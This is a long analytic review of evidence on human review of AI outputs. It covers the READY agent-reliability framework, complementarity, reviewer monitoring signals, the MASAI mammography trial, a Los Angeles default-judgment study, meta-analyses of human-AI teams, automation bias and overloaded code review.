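Chatrath and colleagues' READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment) framework scores an AI agent together with a rule for human review. Its goal is to find the cheapest rule under which the agent and its reviewers reach a required reliability, then check on new cases that they do.

In Chatrath and colleagues' experiment, each agent searched a patient's record to answer an audit question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It could answer yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and it had to state its confidence as a percentage. The review rule was a threshold. The system accepted verdicts at or above a certain confidence and referred the rest to a clinician. If *k* is the share of verdicts accepted without review, *p* the share of those that are correct, and *h*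 the share of referred cases that are correct after review, the reliability of the whole arrangement is:

*k·p* + (1 − *k*)·*h*

Chatrath and colleagues split 750 cases at random into two halves. On the first half, they looked for the threshold that referred the fewest cases while keeping the estimated reliability at least five points above the target. They then applied that threshold unchanged to the other 375 cases. An agent qualified only if the lower 95 per cent confidence bound on its reliability reached the target.

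The five-point margin is needed because a threshold that looks best on one set of cases does so partly by luck. Across all the targets tested, 95 per cent of the thresholds qualified with the margin and only 46 per cent without it. Even with the margin, one agent, GLM-5.2, failed at the 76 per cent target. Its estimated reliability was 76.2 per cent, but the lower bound was 72.5 per cent. It referred only about 11 per cent of cases, too few for even perfect reviewers to make up the difference.

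The other 15 agents qualified at 76 per cent, although one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so only by referring every case. Chatrath and colleagues emphasise the comparison between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were almost equally accurate on their own (72.8 and 72.5 per cent). To qualify, GPT-5.4 had to refer 39.2 per cent of cases to a clinician and Sonnet 5 only 29.6 per cent. The researchers attribute the gap to Sonnet 5's more informative confidence scores. Given one correct and one incorrect verdict picked at random, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the correct one about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for GPT-5.4.

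This illustrates well why an agent's accuracy alone does not determine how much review it needs, but the two agents were less evenly matched than it suggests. The accuracy figures come from the first half of the cases and the review shares from the second. According to the breakdown of verdicts for the second half, Sonnet 5 was right on 282 of the 375 cases (75.2 per cent) and GPT-5.4 on 260 (69.3 per cent). The review shares also depend on how finely an agent grades its confidence. Qwen 3.7 Plus had the same accuracy as MiniMax M3 on the first half and more informative confidence scores, yet it had to refer 61.9 per cent of cases and MiniMax only 33.9 per cent, because no available threshold was close to the one it needed. Chatrath and colleagues report this and recommend comparing agents across a range of targets.

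### What READY assumes about the reviewer

No clinician reviewed the referred cases. Chatrath and colleagues instead assume that review produces the right verdict 90 per cent of the time for every agent, threshold and case. They acknowledge that their results depend on this assumption. Their confidence bounds include uncertainty about the verdicts accepted without review, but not about the 90 per cent rate.

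Sonnet 5's estimated reliability under its review rule is 85.6 per cent, which implies that 221 of the 264 verdicts accepted without review were correct. Since Sonnet 5 was right on 282 cases altogether, it must have been right on 61 of the 111 cases it referred, or 55 per cent. If the clinicians had approved all its verdicts on those cases, the reliability would have stayed at 75.2 per cent. The whole improvement of about ten points therefore comes from assuming that clinicians would raise accuracy on the referred cases from 55 per cent to 90. To do so while leaving all 61 correct verdicts alone, they would have to fix about 39 of the 50 wrong ones, or 78 per cent.

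Clinicians might well manage that, but the referred cases are those where the agent was least confident, and people may also find them harder than average. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers' success rate could vary with the cases referred, but their main analysis keeps it constant.

They also repeated the analysis with different assumptions. With reviewers who are right only 80 per cent of the time, nine of the 16 agents could qualify at the 76 per cent target only by referring every case. The contrast between the two agents changes as well:

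| Assumed accuracy of review | Cases Sonnet 5 refers | Cases GPT-5.4 refers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% |
| 85% | 29.6% | 49.9% |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| 95% | 25.6% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% |

With perfect reviewers the gap nearly disappears. How much more review GPT-5.4 needs therefore depends heavily on people whose performance nobody measured.

READY scores the agent and its review rule as one system, which is the right thing to measure. But this experiment gives no evidence that the reviewers deserve any credit, because their contribution was an input to the calculation. It supports only the claim that the system would reach a given reliability if the reviewers were as good as assumed.

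The condition is at least easy to check. For each agent, Chatrath and colleagues give the lowest review accuracy at which it would have qualified under their chosen threshold. The figures are 67.7 per cent for Sonnet 5 and 80.5 per cent for GPT-5.4. A hospital could give its clinicians 50 referred cases and have an independent panel judge the results. If the clinicians got 40 right, the one-sided lower confidence bound on their accuracy would be about 68 per cent, just enough for Sonnet 5 but well short of the accuracy required for GPT-5.4. READY also allows for recording what reviewers do with every referred case. Reliability could then be measured by counting correct outcomes, without assuming anything about the reviewers.

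Most of the team works for Scale AI, which sells evaluation services to AI developers and other businesses, so it has a commercial interest in persuading companies that agents need this kind of testing. Many team members also built the set of audit cases. Neither fact is a reason to doubt the arithmetic, and the paper reports several results that went against the team's expectations, but a test by a hospital with its own clinicians would be more convincing.

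### Whether the pair does better than either alone

READY compares a system with a target. Research on people working with AI more often compares the pair with its members. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define complementarity for a particular task and set of cases. Let *L*<sub>H</sub>, *L*<sub>AI</sub> and *L*<sub>HAI</sub> be the losses of the person alone, the AI system alone and the two together. A loss is any suitable measure of error, and for the dose service it can simply be the share of wrong answers. The pair achieves complementarity on those cases if:

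*L*<sub>HAI</sub> < min(*L*<sub>H</sub>, *L*<sub>AI</sub>)

Suppose the AI system is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the pharmacist answering without a draft is wrong 6 per cent of the time, and the reviewed service is wrong 4.8 per cent of the time. The service achieves complementarity by a margin of 1.2 percentage points. If the pharmacist alone were wrong only 4 per cent of the time, the service would not achieve complementarity, even though her review would still remove more than half of the AI system's errors.

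Complementarity is therefore a stricter test than whether the reviewer adds anything. The reviewer adds something if the service outperforms the AI system alone, but complementarity requires the service to outperform the pharmacist alone as well. Testing this means measuring how well she answers questions without seeing a draft, which most services have no reason to record.

Ferrario and colleagues argue that past complementarity is evidence that a person and an AI system form a reliable process. They extend computational reliabilism, discussed earlier, by treating a person and an AI system working together under fixed rules as a single process. A third party such as a patient is justified in accepting an answer from that process if it is reliable. No single measurement establishes reliability, so they look for three kinds of indicators: how well the process performs, whether it meets the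 standards of its field, and whether institutions train people, monitor results and manage changes.

Complementarity belongs to the first kind. If the pair has repeatedly made fewer errors than either member working alone, that suggests the two are catching each other's mistakes, which gives a patient some reason to trust later answers.

They regard complementarity, where the pair outperforms both the person and the AI system alone, as neither a necessary nor a sufficient indicator. No pair can beat an AI system that never makes a mistake, but a person who always follows its advice will also be right every time. Conversely, two poor performers can achieve complementarity. If the AI system is wrong 45 per cent of the time, the person 40 per cent and the pair 35 per cent, the pair passes the test but is still wrong too often for any patient to rely on it. A good average can also hide a group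 of patients for whom the pair does worse than one of its members.

Nobody can observe complementarity while a patient is waiting for an answer, because calculating it requires the right answers, and a service that already had those would not need the AI system. Ferrario and colleagues reply that a past record of complementarity, like any track record, still helps somebody decide whether to accept a new answer. This seems right, provided the process has not changed.

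After an update, the record may no longer apply. In the earlier example of a new model, the reviewed service was 95.2 per cent reliable before the change and 96.2 per cent reliable afterwards. Suppose the pharmacist alone is right 94 per cent of the time. The service achieved complementarity with the old model because it was more reliable than either the pharmacist or the model, which alone was right 90 per cent of the time. The new model alone is right 97.5 per cent of the time, more often than the reviewed service, so complementarity disappeared even though patients were getting more correct answers than before.

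The definition also leaves out the time and other resources that working together takes. Ferrario and colleagues describe a forensic examiner who uses speaker-recognition software to compare voices on recordings. She and the software are both accurate and usually agree, so combining them brings only a small gain, while every extra round of checking takes up her time and has to withstand questioning in court. Ferrario and colleagues therefore subtract the resources used, multiplied by a conversion rate λ, from the gain in accuracy. Each institution has to choose λ according to how much improvement it wants for each hour or pound it spends.

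For the dose service, a gain of 1.2 points means twelve fewer wrong answers in every 1,000. If reviewing 1,000 drafts takes 25 hours, that is about one fewer error for every two hours of review. The formula doesn't subtract the time the pharmacist would have spent answering the questions herself. If that is 80 hours, the service might be worth having even with no gain in accuracy, though without a gain it would fail the test of complementarity.

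A more basic problem with treating complementarity as evidence of reliability is that establishing it requires measuring how often the pair is wrong, and that error rate is more direct evidence. A patient who knows that 95.2 per cent of released answers are correct learns little more about the next answer from hearing that the pharmacist alone would have got 94 per cent right. Complementarity does show that both members contributed, which bears on who deserves credit for the result and is useful to a manager who is thinking of dropping one of them. Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to require complementarity, because institutions might then pursue a relative score at the expense of the reliability of the process.

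### Signs that a reviewer is working

A full measurement takes too much work to repeat every week, so a service also needs easier ways to check that review is still taking place. Ghanem suggests several, and the simplest is to compare how often the reviewer overrides the AI system with how often the system is known to be wrong. If the system makes mistakes and the reviewer never overrides it, the reviewer is not reviewing, even if the official procedure requires it.

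The comparison also puts a ceiling on the catch rate. If the AI system is wrong in 100 of every 1,000 drafts and the pharmacist changes only ten, she cannot have fixed more than 10 per cent of the errors. But a pharmacist who changed 100 drafts chosen at random would match the error rate while changing only about ten wrong drafts and 90 correct ones. So although a low override rate can show that review has failed, a higher rate cannot show that it is working. The known error rate must also be up to date and come from an independent check. If a new model makes only 25 errors per 1,000 drafts, a fall in overrides from 88 to 26 might be no cause for concern.

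Review time works in much the same way. Ghanem proposes comparing the median time that reviewers take with the time available, and monitoring the length of the queue. If the pharmacist typically approves a 150-word answer in two seconds, she is not reading it. Taking a minute does not show that she read it carefully, because she may have been doing something else.

The catch rate on seeded errors is more informative, especially when the service tracks it over time. If the service planted ten errors a week, the rate for any one week would be very uncertain, but a fall lasting two or three months would be hard to explain as chance. Ghanem also recommends occasionally testing reviewers without the AI system, in case they are losing the skill to do the task themselves. For the pharmacist, this would mean working out some doses from the question alone.

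Ghanem also suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. The service can then count how often the two disagree and how often the reviewer defers to the machine. Where an independent panel has established the right answer, the service can also use these first judgements to measure how accurate the pharmacist is without a draft, which is needed to test for complementarity. Recording them takes time and loses some of the benefit of having a draft, so the service might do this for only one question in twenty.

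Ghanem's paper reports no data on how well any of these signs predicts the catch rate on real errors. The signs may also become less useful once reviewers know about them. A pharmacist whose manager monitors them can easily raise her override rate by rewording a few correct answers, and can increase her review time by leaving each draft open longer. Catching seeded errors without reading the drafts is harder, provided she cannot tell which errors are seeded.

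## Cases in which human review made the output more reliable

Two recent studies scored people and an AI system working together on real cases, using a separate source for the right answers. One is a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden, and the other is an experiment in which law students checked debt claims from a Los Angeles court. In both, people with AI did better than people without it. It is harder to tell how much the people added to the AI, which is what matters in deciding whether a supervised pipeline deserves credit for its reviewers.

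### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each woman's breast X-rays, and the clinic recalls women with suspicious findings for further tests. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial replaced part of this double reading with software. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women, screened at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022, either to standard double reading or to reading with AI support (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

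The software gave each examination a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 9 or below, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2 per cent of the total. The software also flagged roughly the top 1 per cent as "extra-high-risk", and radiologists were instructed to recall the women in this group unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but they switched on the software's image marks only after reading the image themselves. They made every final decision and could take a difficult case to a meeting where two of them decided together.

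| | AI with one or two radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Screening with AI support found 29 per cent more cancers per woman screened, with almost the same number of false alarms and 44 per cent fewer readings. Pathology reports, rather than the radiologists' verdicts, established who had cancer. But only recalled women had further tests, so a cancer that both the software and the radiologist missed would not be found until later.

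The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. That difference could easily be chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. The result did rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, which was the trial's aim.

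Gommers and colleagues also report that screening with AI support detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for double reading. Both correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer. The detection figures count a cancer as missed only if it came to light during follow-up. Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, a 29 per cent increase, but only 11 fewer appeared as interval cancers. Most of the others would presumably have turned up at a later screening or never caused any trouble, so the increase does not mean that 29 per cent fewer women had a cancer missed. Finding the extra cancers early may still help, because the invasive ones were mostly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

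### What the radiologists contributed

The MASAI trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it. Wendie Berg, a radiologist interviewed by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), says the result makes a good case for having AI replace one of the two human readers. The trial supports that, but it doesn't isolate what the remaining radiologist contributed, because the AI didn't decide alone in any group.

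The published counts nevertheless suggest that the radiologists were right about most of the flagged women they sent home. The software flagged 655 women as extra-high-risk. Radiologists recalled only 38.9 per cent of them, or about 255, and sent the other 400 or so home. The whole AI-supported group had only 82 interval cancers, so at least 318 of those 400 women had no cancer that came to light before their next screening, although some may have had a slow-growing cancer that a later screening would find.

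The radiologists also found cancers in women without the flag. They recalled 255 flagged women, so at least 83 of the 338 cancers were in unflagged women. A clinic that recalled only flagged women would have missed those cancers. Recalling everyone who scored 10 would have meant recalling 3,800 women, more than three times as many as the radiologists recalled.

So the radiologists clearly improved on both of these simple rules. A threshold between the two might have done better, and the trial does not show how the radiologists compare with the best rule the software could follow by itself. Researchers could estimate this from the stored scores by counting how many known cancers scored above each possible threshold.

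ScreenTrustCAD, a study of 55,581 women in Stockholm, comes closer to separating the contributions. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, it used a paired design, which lets researchers compare different combinations of readers on the same women. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review, reports that one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250. The study also tested AI as the only initial reader, but Hernström and colleagues explain that the images it flagged still went to a meeting of two radiologists, who could see the AI's findings before deciding on a recall.

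*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a later analysis by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, found that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the AI had flagged their images than if a radiologist had. This is a good sign for the AI's flags, but it is partly due to the radiologists, who had already discarded the flags they thought were false.

Some indirect evidence suggests that AI alone would not have matched the MASAI result. Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening*, say that AI compares well with individual radiologists but cannot match the multi-reader systems that screening programmes use in Australia, Sweden and the UK. In MASAI, AI with radiologists did at least as well as such a system, which suggests that the radiologists improved the result. But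 this inference combines results from different countries and software, and newer software may have narrowed the gap.

The radiologists' contribution may also be concentrated in a minority of cases. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports on a March 2026 study in which radiologists did not read the examinations that the AI rated low-risk, about two-thirds of the total. The cancer detection rate rose by 15 per cent, and the recall rate rose by about the same amount. In MASAI, one radiologist read every low-risk examination, and these results suggest that many of those readings may have made little difference. The detection rate alone cannot settle that, because it leaves out any cancers among the women whose images no radiologist read.

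### Debt claims in Los Angeles

When someone sued over a debt does not respond, a court can grant a default judgment, so the creditor wins without a contest. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6 per cent of debt collection cases, so court staff may be the only people who check the claim. They must verify over a dozen legal requirements and spend an average of four minutes on each case.

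Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to companies that buy old debts. They concluded that the court should have refused judgment in 4 per cent of the cases and awarded less money in 10 per cent. They then used the language model GPT-4.1 to build an assistant that searches the case file, indicates whether each requirement is met and links to the passages that support its answer.

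To test the assistant, the researchers recruited 66 law students and trained them for 80 minutes. Each student then reviewed 12 cases, spending up to ten minutes on each. The researchers randomly chose which students could see the assistant's recommendations. The students judged seven requirements, including whether the creditor had sued within four years of the last payment and whether it had shown who had owned the debt since the original lender wrote it off. At least three trained research assistants had independently assessed each case, and their majority view counted as correct.

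The analysis covers 204 case reviews in each group, just over half the number expected if 66 students each reviewed 12 cases. Worledge and colleagues do not explain the difference. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments in these reviews, with simple averages of the rounded figures in the last row.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
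| Last payment date and time limit | 78 | 87 | 88 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86 | 94 | 95 |
| Debtor's address | 85 | 89 | 92 |
| Chain of ownership | 88 | 92 | 93 |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| Sworn declaration | 97 | 98 | 99 |
| Request consistent with the original complaint | 90 | 93 | 91 |
| Average | 88.4 | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The main result is that students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about a quarter faster with the assistant than without it. The accuracy difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it measures what the assistant added to the students. To measure what the students added to the assistant, we have to compare students using the assistant with the assistant alone. The students were on average only one point more accurate, and Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that this advantage is not statistically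 significant. When checking whether the request matched the complaint, students with the assistant were less accurate than the assistant alone.

Worledge and colleagues also say that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but give no overall percentage. By the figures in the table, the assistant was wrong in about 104 of 1,428 judgments, and students using it were wrong in about 90. If they corrected more than half of the 104 mistakes, they must also have overruled at least 38 or so correct recommendations, which would explain why the net gain was small. The catch rate would then be above 50 per cent and the harm rate about 3 per cent or more. At rates like these, the break-even point is around 94 or 95 per cent accuracy, only slightly above the assistant's 92.7, so the same students would probably lower the accuracy of a somewhat better assistant.

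Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, though, because only 89 of the 1,428 judgments involved a real defect. Someone who marked every requirement "satisfied" would have been right 93.8 per cent of the time, as often as the students with the assistant, but would have caught none of the defects.

The reported rates imply that students with the assistant caught about 75 of the 89 defects and raised about 77 mistaken objections, while students working alone caught about 67 and raised about 145. The assistant therefore helped mainly by reducing mistaken objections. The accuracy figures don't include how many defects the assistant flagged by itself, which we would need to know before crediting the students with the defects they caught. A court may care much more about missed defects than about mistaken objections, since a wrongly granted judgment can lead to deductions from someone's wages.

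The court itself granted every request in a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, although six had defects serious enough for refusal. In the experiment, the students saw cases with such defects 11 times, and rejected eight without the assistant and nine with it. The numbers are small, and the students knew they were in a study of error checking, but the results suggest that careful human review can catch serious errors that routine review lets through, even without AI.

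### Which conditions explain the improvement

Reviewers seem most likely to help when they have information the machine lacks, can see its errors, have enough time and learn how their decisions turned out. Each study had some of these conditions, but neither varied any of them separately. Both randomised only whether people had the AI system's help.

Human reviewers sometimes have information that the system lacks. In the AI-supported group of MASAI, radiologists recalled 169 women (15 per cent of all recalls) because of symptoms the women had reported, which software that scores X-rays cannot take into account. This plausibly helped, but Hernström and colleagues do not say how many of the 169 had cancer. The law students had the same files as the assistant. Their only possible advantage was that they could look at any page, while the assistant retrieved only four or ten pages per question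 from files that averaged about 55. Since retrieval rarely failed during development, this advantage was probably small.

**Visible errors.** A student who doubted the date of a last payment could follow the link and read the date in the creditor's own filing, which takes much less work than finding it. Easier checking may explain why the assistant improved students' accuracy most on three requirements that involve searching many pages for a particular fact. But on two of those three, the payment date and the balance, the students were only about one point more accurate than the assistant. Worledge and colleagues included the links because earlier research had found that evidence people can check may reduce their reliance on wrong advice, but the experiment did not test the links' effect because no group saw recommendations without them.

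The radiologists also read each image before turning on the software's marks, which may have protected their own judgement, although they had already seen the risk score. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to make the radiologists quicker to suspect cancer in high-risk images and slower to do so in low-risk ones. The students saw the assistant's recommendation straight away. This may be why they added so little to it, but they also had far less experience than the radiologists.

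The students had up to ten minutes for each case, while court staff average four. The extra time might explain why the students rejected defective claims that the court would have let through, but so might their checklist and fresh training. Worledge and colleagues suspect that unaided reviewers would miss more under a shorter limit. In Sweden, sending most examinations to only one radiologist greatly reduced the number of readings, which could have left more time for difficult cases. Hernström and colleagues counted readings but not minutes, so the trial cannot show whether radiologists used the time that way.

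Radiologists get feedback on their decisions when they find out whether the women they recalled had cancer. Hernström and colleagues suggest that this may have taught them to use the software better and trust it more, because the increase in detection with AI was 20 per cent among the first 80,000 women and 29 per cent in the full trial. The interim figures in *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* allow a rough check. With AI support, the detection rate rose from 6.1 per 1,000 among the first 80,000 women to about 7.2 among the remaining 26,000. But the rate without AI fell from 5.1 to about 4.5, which learning to use the software cannot explain. The later figures are based on only about 150 cancers, so the whole change could well be due to chance.

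This feedback is also one-sided. Radiologists soon learn when they have recalled a healthy woman, but they may not learn that they sent home a woman with cancer until much later, if at all. The feedback should therefore help them avoid false alarms more than missed cancers. But feedback isn't always enough. Court staff in Los Angeles often have months of experience and receive feedback from judges, yet the court granted all 92 requests in the sample.

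Expertise is another possible explanation. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience reading screening images. *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*, an outside commentary from Science Media Centre Spain, lists their experience among the reasons the results may not apply elsewhere. The trial also used only one AI system, one type of X-ray machine and one country's screening programme. The students, by contrast, were new to debt cases, and on average they were less accurate than the assistant on every requirement. Their mistakes may have differed from the assistant's, but their one-point advantage over it is too small to show that this helped.

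The studies also differ in how long people worked with the AI. The students used the assistant during a single four-hour session. Worledge and colleagues warn that people might come to rely on it too much, or too little, over weeks and months, and they are planning a year-long study with the court. The Swedish radiologists worked with their software for about 20 months, and the benefit showed no sign of shrinking. That is mild evidence that they did not become complacent, at least in a clinic where they still made the final decision and regularly saw the software raise false alarms.

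## Cases in which human review added little or nothing

People usually do better with an AI system than without one, as the Swedish radiologists and the Los Angeles law students did. But in studies that also test the AI system by itself, people and AI together do worse, on average, than the better of the two does alone.

### Pooled results from experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment scored people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The review put the different kinds of score on a common scale using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On average, the combination scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than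 whichever of people or AI did better alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 lower).

Whether combining a human with an AI helped depended on the task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination scored 0.27 below the better of the human and the AI working alone. When they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, it scored 0.19 above. Only 34 comparisons involved open-ended work, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Approving or rejecting a draft is a choice between options, so the loss is the more relevant result for most reviewers.

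Whether people or the AI system were better at the task had a larger effect. When people were better, the combination scored 0.46 above people alone. When the AI system was better, the combination scored 0.54 below the AI system alone. In over 95 per cent of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's output, much as a reviewer does. One research team that the review cites used this design for several tasks. Its AI system detected fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, and people alone managed 55 per cent. People who saw the AI system's predictions managed 69 per cent, or 40 fewer correct answers per 1,000 than the AI system alone. On photographs of birds, the AI system was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with its help.

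Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI system. That would explain the pattern, but the pooled experiments differ in too many ways to confirm it. Using the higher of the human-only and AI-only scores as the baseline also favours whichever was raised by chance in that experiment. When the two scores are close, this makes the combination look slightly worse than it is.

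This evidence runs to mid-2023 and mostly concerns older kinds of AI. There were signs that the loss was shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the review found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023.

Newer evidence doesn't support that. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

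Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the update included the AI system alone, so the other nine-tenths cannot show whether the people contributed anything. For example, people gained more from AI that explained its answers, but perhaps only because the explanations persuaded them to accept more of a good system's output. Human-AI combinations compared more favourably with the better of the two working alone when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The researchers treat the benefit of dividing the work as a hypothesis to test, because those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

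### Showing people the model's two best answers

A reviewer is most useful on the questions the AI system gets wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could help the language model GPT-5-mini on questions about science, facts, long documents and deception. They recruited more than 420 people online without selecting for expertise. On 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9 per cent of the time, while the majority answer of people working alone was right 49.9 per cent of the time.

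People were right and the model was wrong on 8.9 per cent of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have been right on about 78 per cent. The best rule that used the confidence of the model and the people was right on 69.3 per cent, 0.4 points above the model alone. The model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence did little to show where people could help.

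The researchers then took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. On the 122 such questions in the test set, people's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, compared with 37.7 per cent for the model alone. Seeing the two candidates raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the model's answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily have been chance.

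Xu and colleagues conclude that people mostly adopted good suggestions and seldom overruled bad ones. Participants tended to fix on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct. The numbers are small, though, and a larger study might find that the gain of 5.3 points on questions the model got wrong was real. The model was wrong on about 76 of the 122 questions, so even that gain accounts for a third of the overall improvement. Specialists might also have done better, since the test included graduate-level science questions that most people cannot answer.

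### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias could explain why people fail to overrule a machine. A reviewer who sees an answer on the screen has a reason to stop looking, and after a run of correct answers, further checking seems unnecessary. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that reproduced these conditions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

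According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the AI suggestion was right but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3 and 45.5 per cent, but still missed more than half of the errors. At those rates, they would improve on an AI system's accuracy only if the system were right less than about 72 per cent of the time. The suggestions were simulated and were wrong in 30 per cent of cases, more often than a real product normally would be, so radiologists in a working clinic may catch errors at a different rate.

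AI training does not seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025 with physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 physicians could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, and the group that received advice with deliberate errors had significantly lower diagnostic scores. Part of the gap may be due to the other group's good advice, since even physicians who rejected every planted error would have had less help.

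A wrong answer is harder to reject when evidence appears to support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions. They then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

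In 48 cases, a physician's first answer was right and the assistant's was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the assistant, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The links that let reviewers check an answer, like those in the Los Angeles experiment, can therefore also mislead them. However, the supportive sources were not assigned at random, and some of the questions that had them may have been harder.

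The published counts also show how the assistant would have done alone:

| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | All decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 644 | 92 | 736 |
| Physician right before seeing the assistant's answer | 473 | 48 | 521 |
| Physician right afterwards | 577 | 31 | 608 |

The assistant was right 87.5 per cent of the time, about five points more than the physicians who used it. If we treat the physicians as its reviewers, their catch rate was 34 per cent and their harm rate 10 per cent, so they would have improved a system only if it was right less than about 76 per cent of the time. The physicians fell short partly because they abandoned a correct answer for the assistant's wrong one 17 times, but they also kept a wrong answer 61 times when the assistant had the right one. A reviewer normally starts from the assistant's answer and so might object less often, which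 would lower both the catch rate and the harm rate.

Some studies report much less automation bias. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which accuracy fell after AI advice in only 0.6 per cent of observations. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether more than 25 per cent of the cells in a sample were tumour cells. They gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

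These low percentages are rates over all assessments, including those where the advice was right. An AI system that is wrong once in 200 cases will mislead people in only 0.5 per cent of cases even if they accept every error. The low rates are good news for patients, but measuring a reviewer's catch rate requires counting only the cases in which the AI system was wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* also reports 29 cases in which correct advice fixed a wrong judgement, so on that threshold advice did slightly more harm than good.

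The clearest sign of automation bias is a reviewer who changes a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the machine's answer. Services cannot detect this unless they record the reviewer's first judgement.

### More changes than people can read

Reviewers can also fail because they get too much work. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before merging them into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44.

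The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

The remaining human review also became thinner. The share of pull requests that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but came to approve twice as many without comment. A single silent approval is weak evidence of careless review, because good code may need no comment. But if reviewers had read the extra changes as carefully as before, the number of comments should have risen too.

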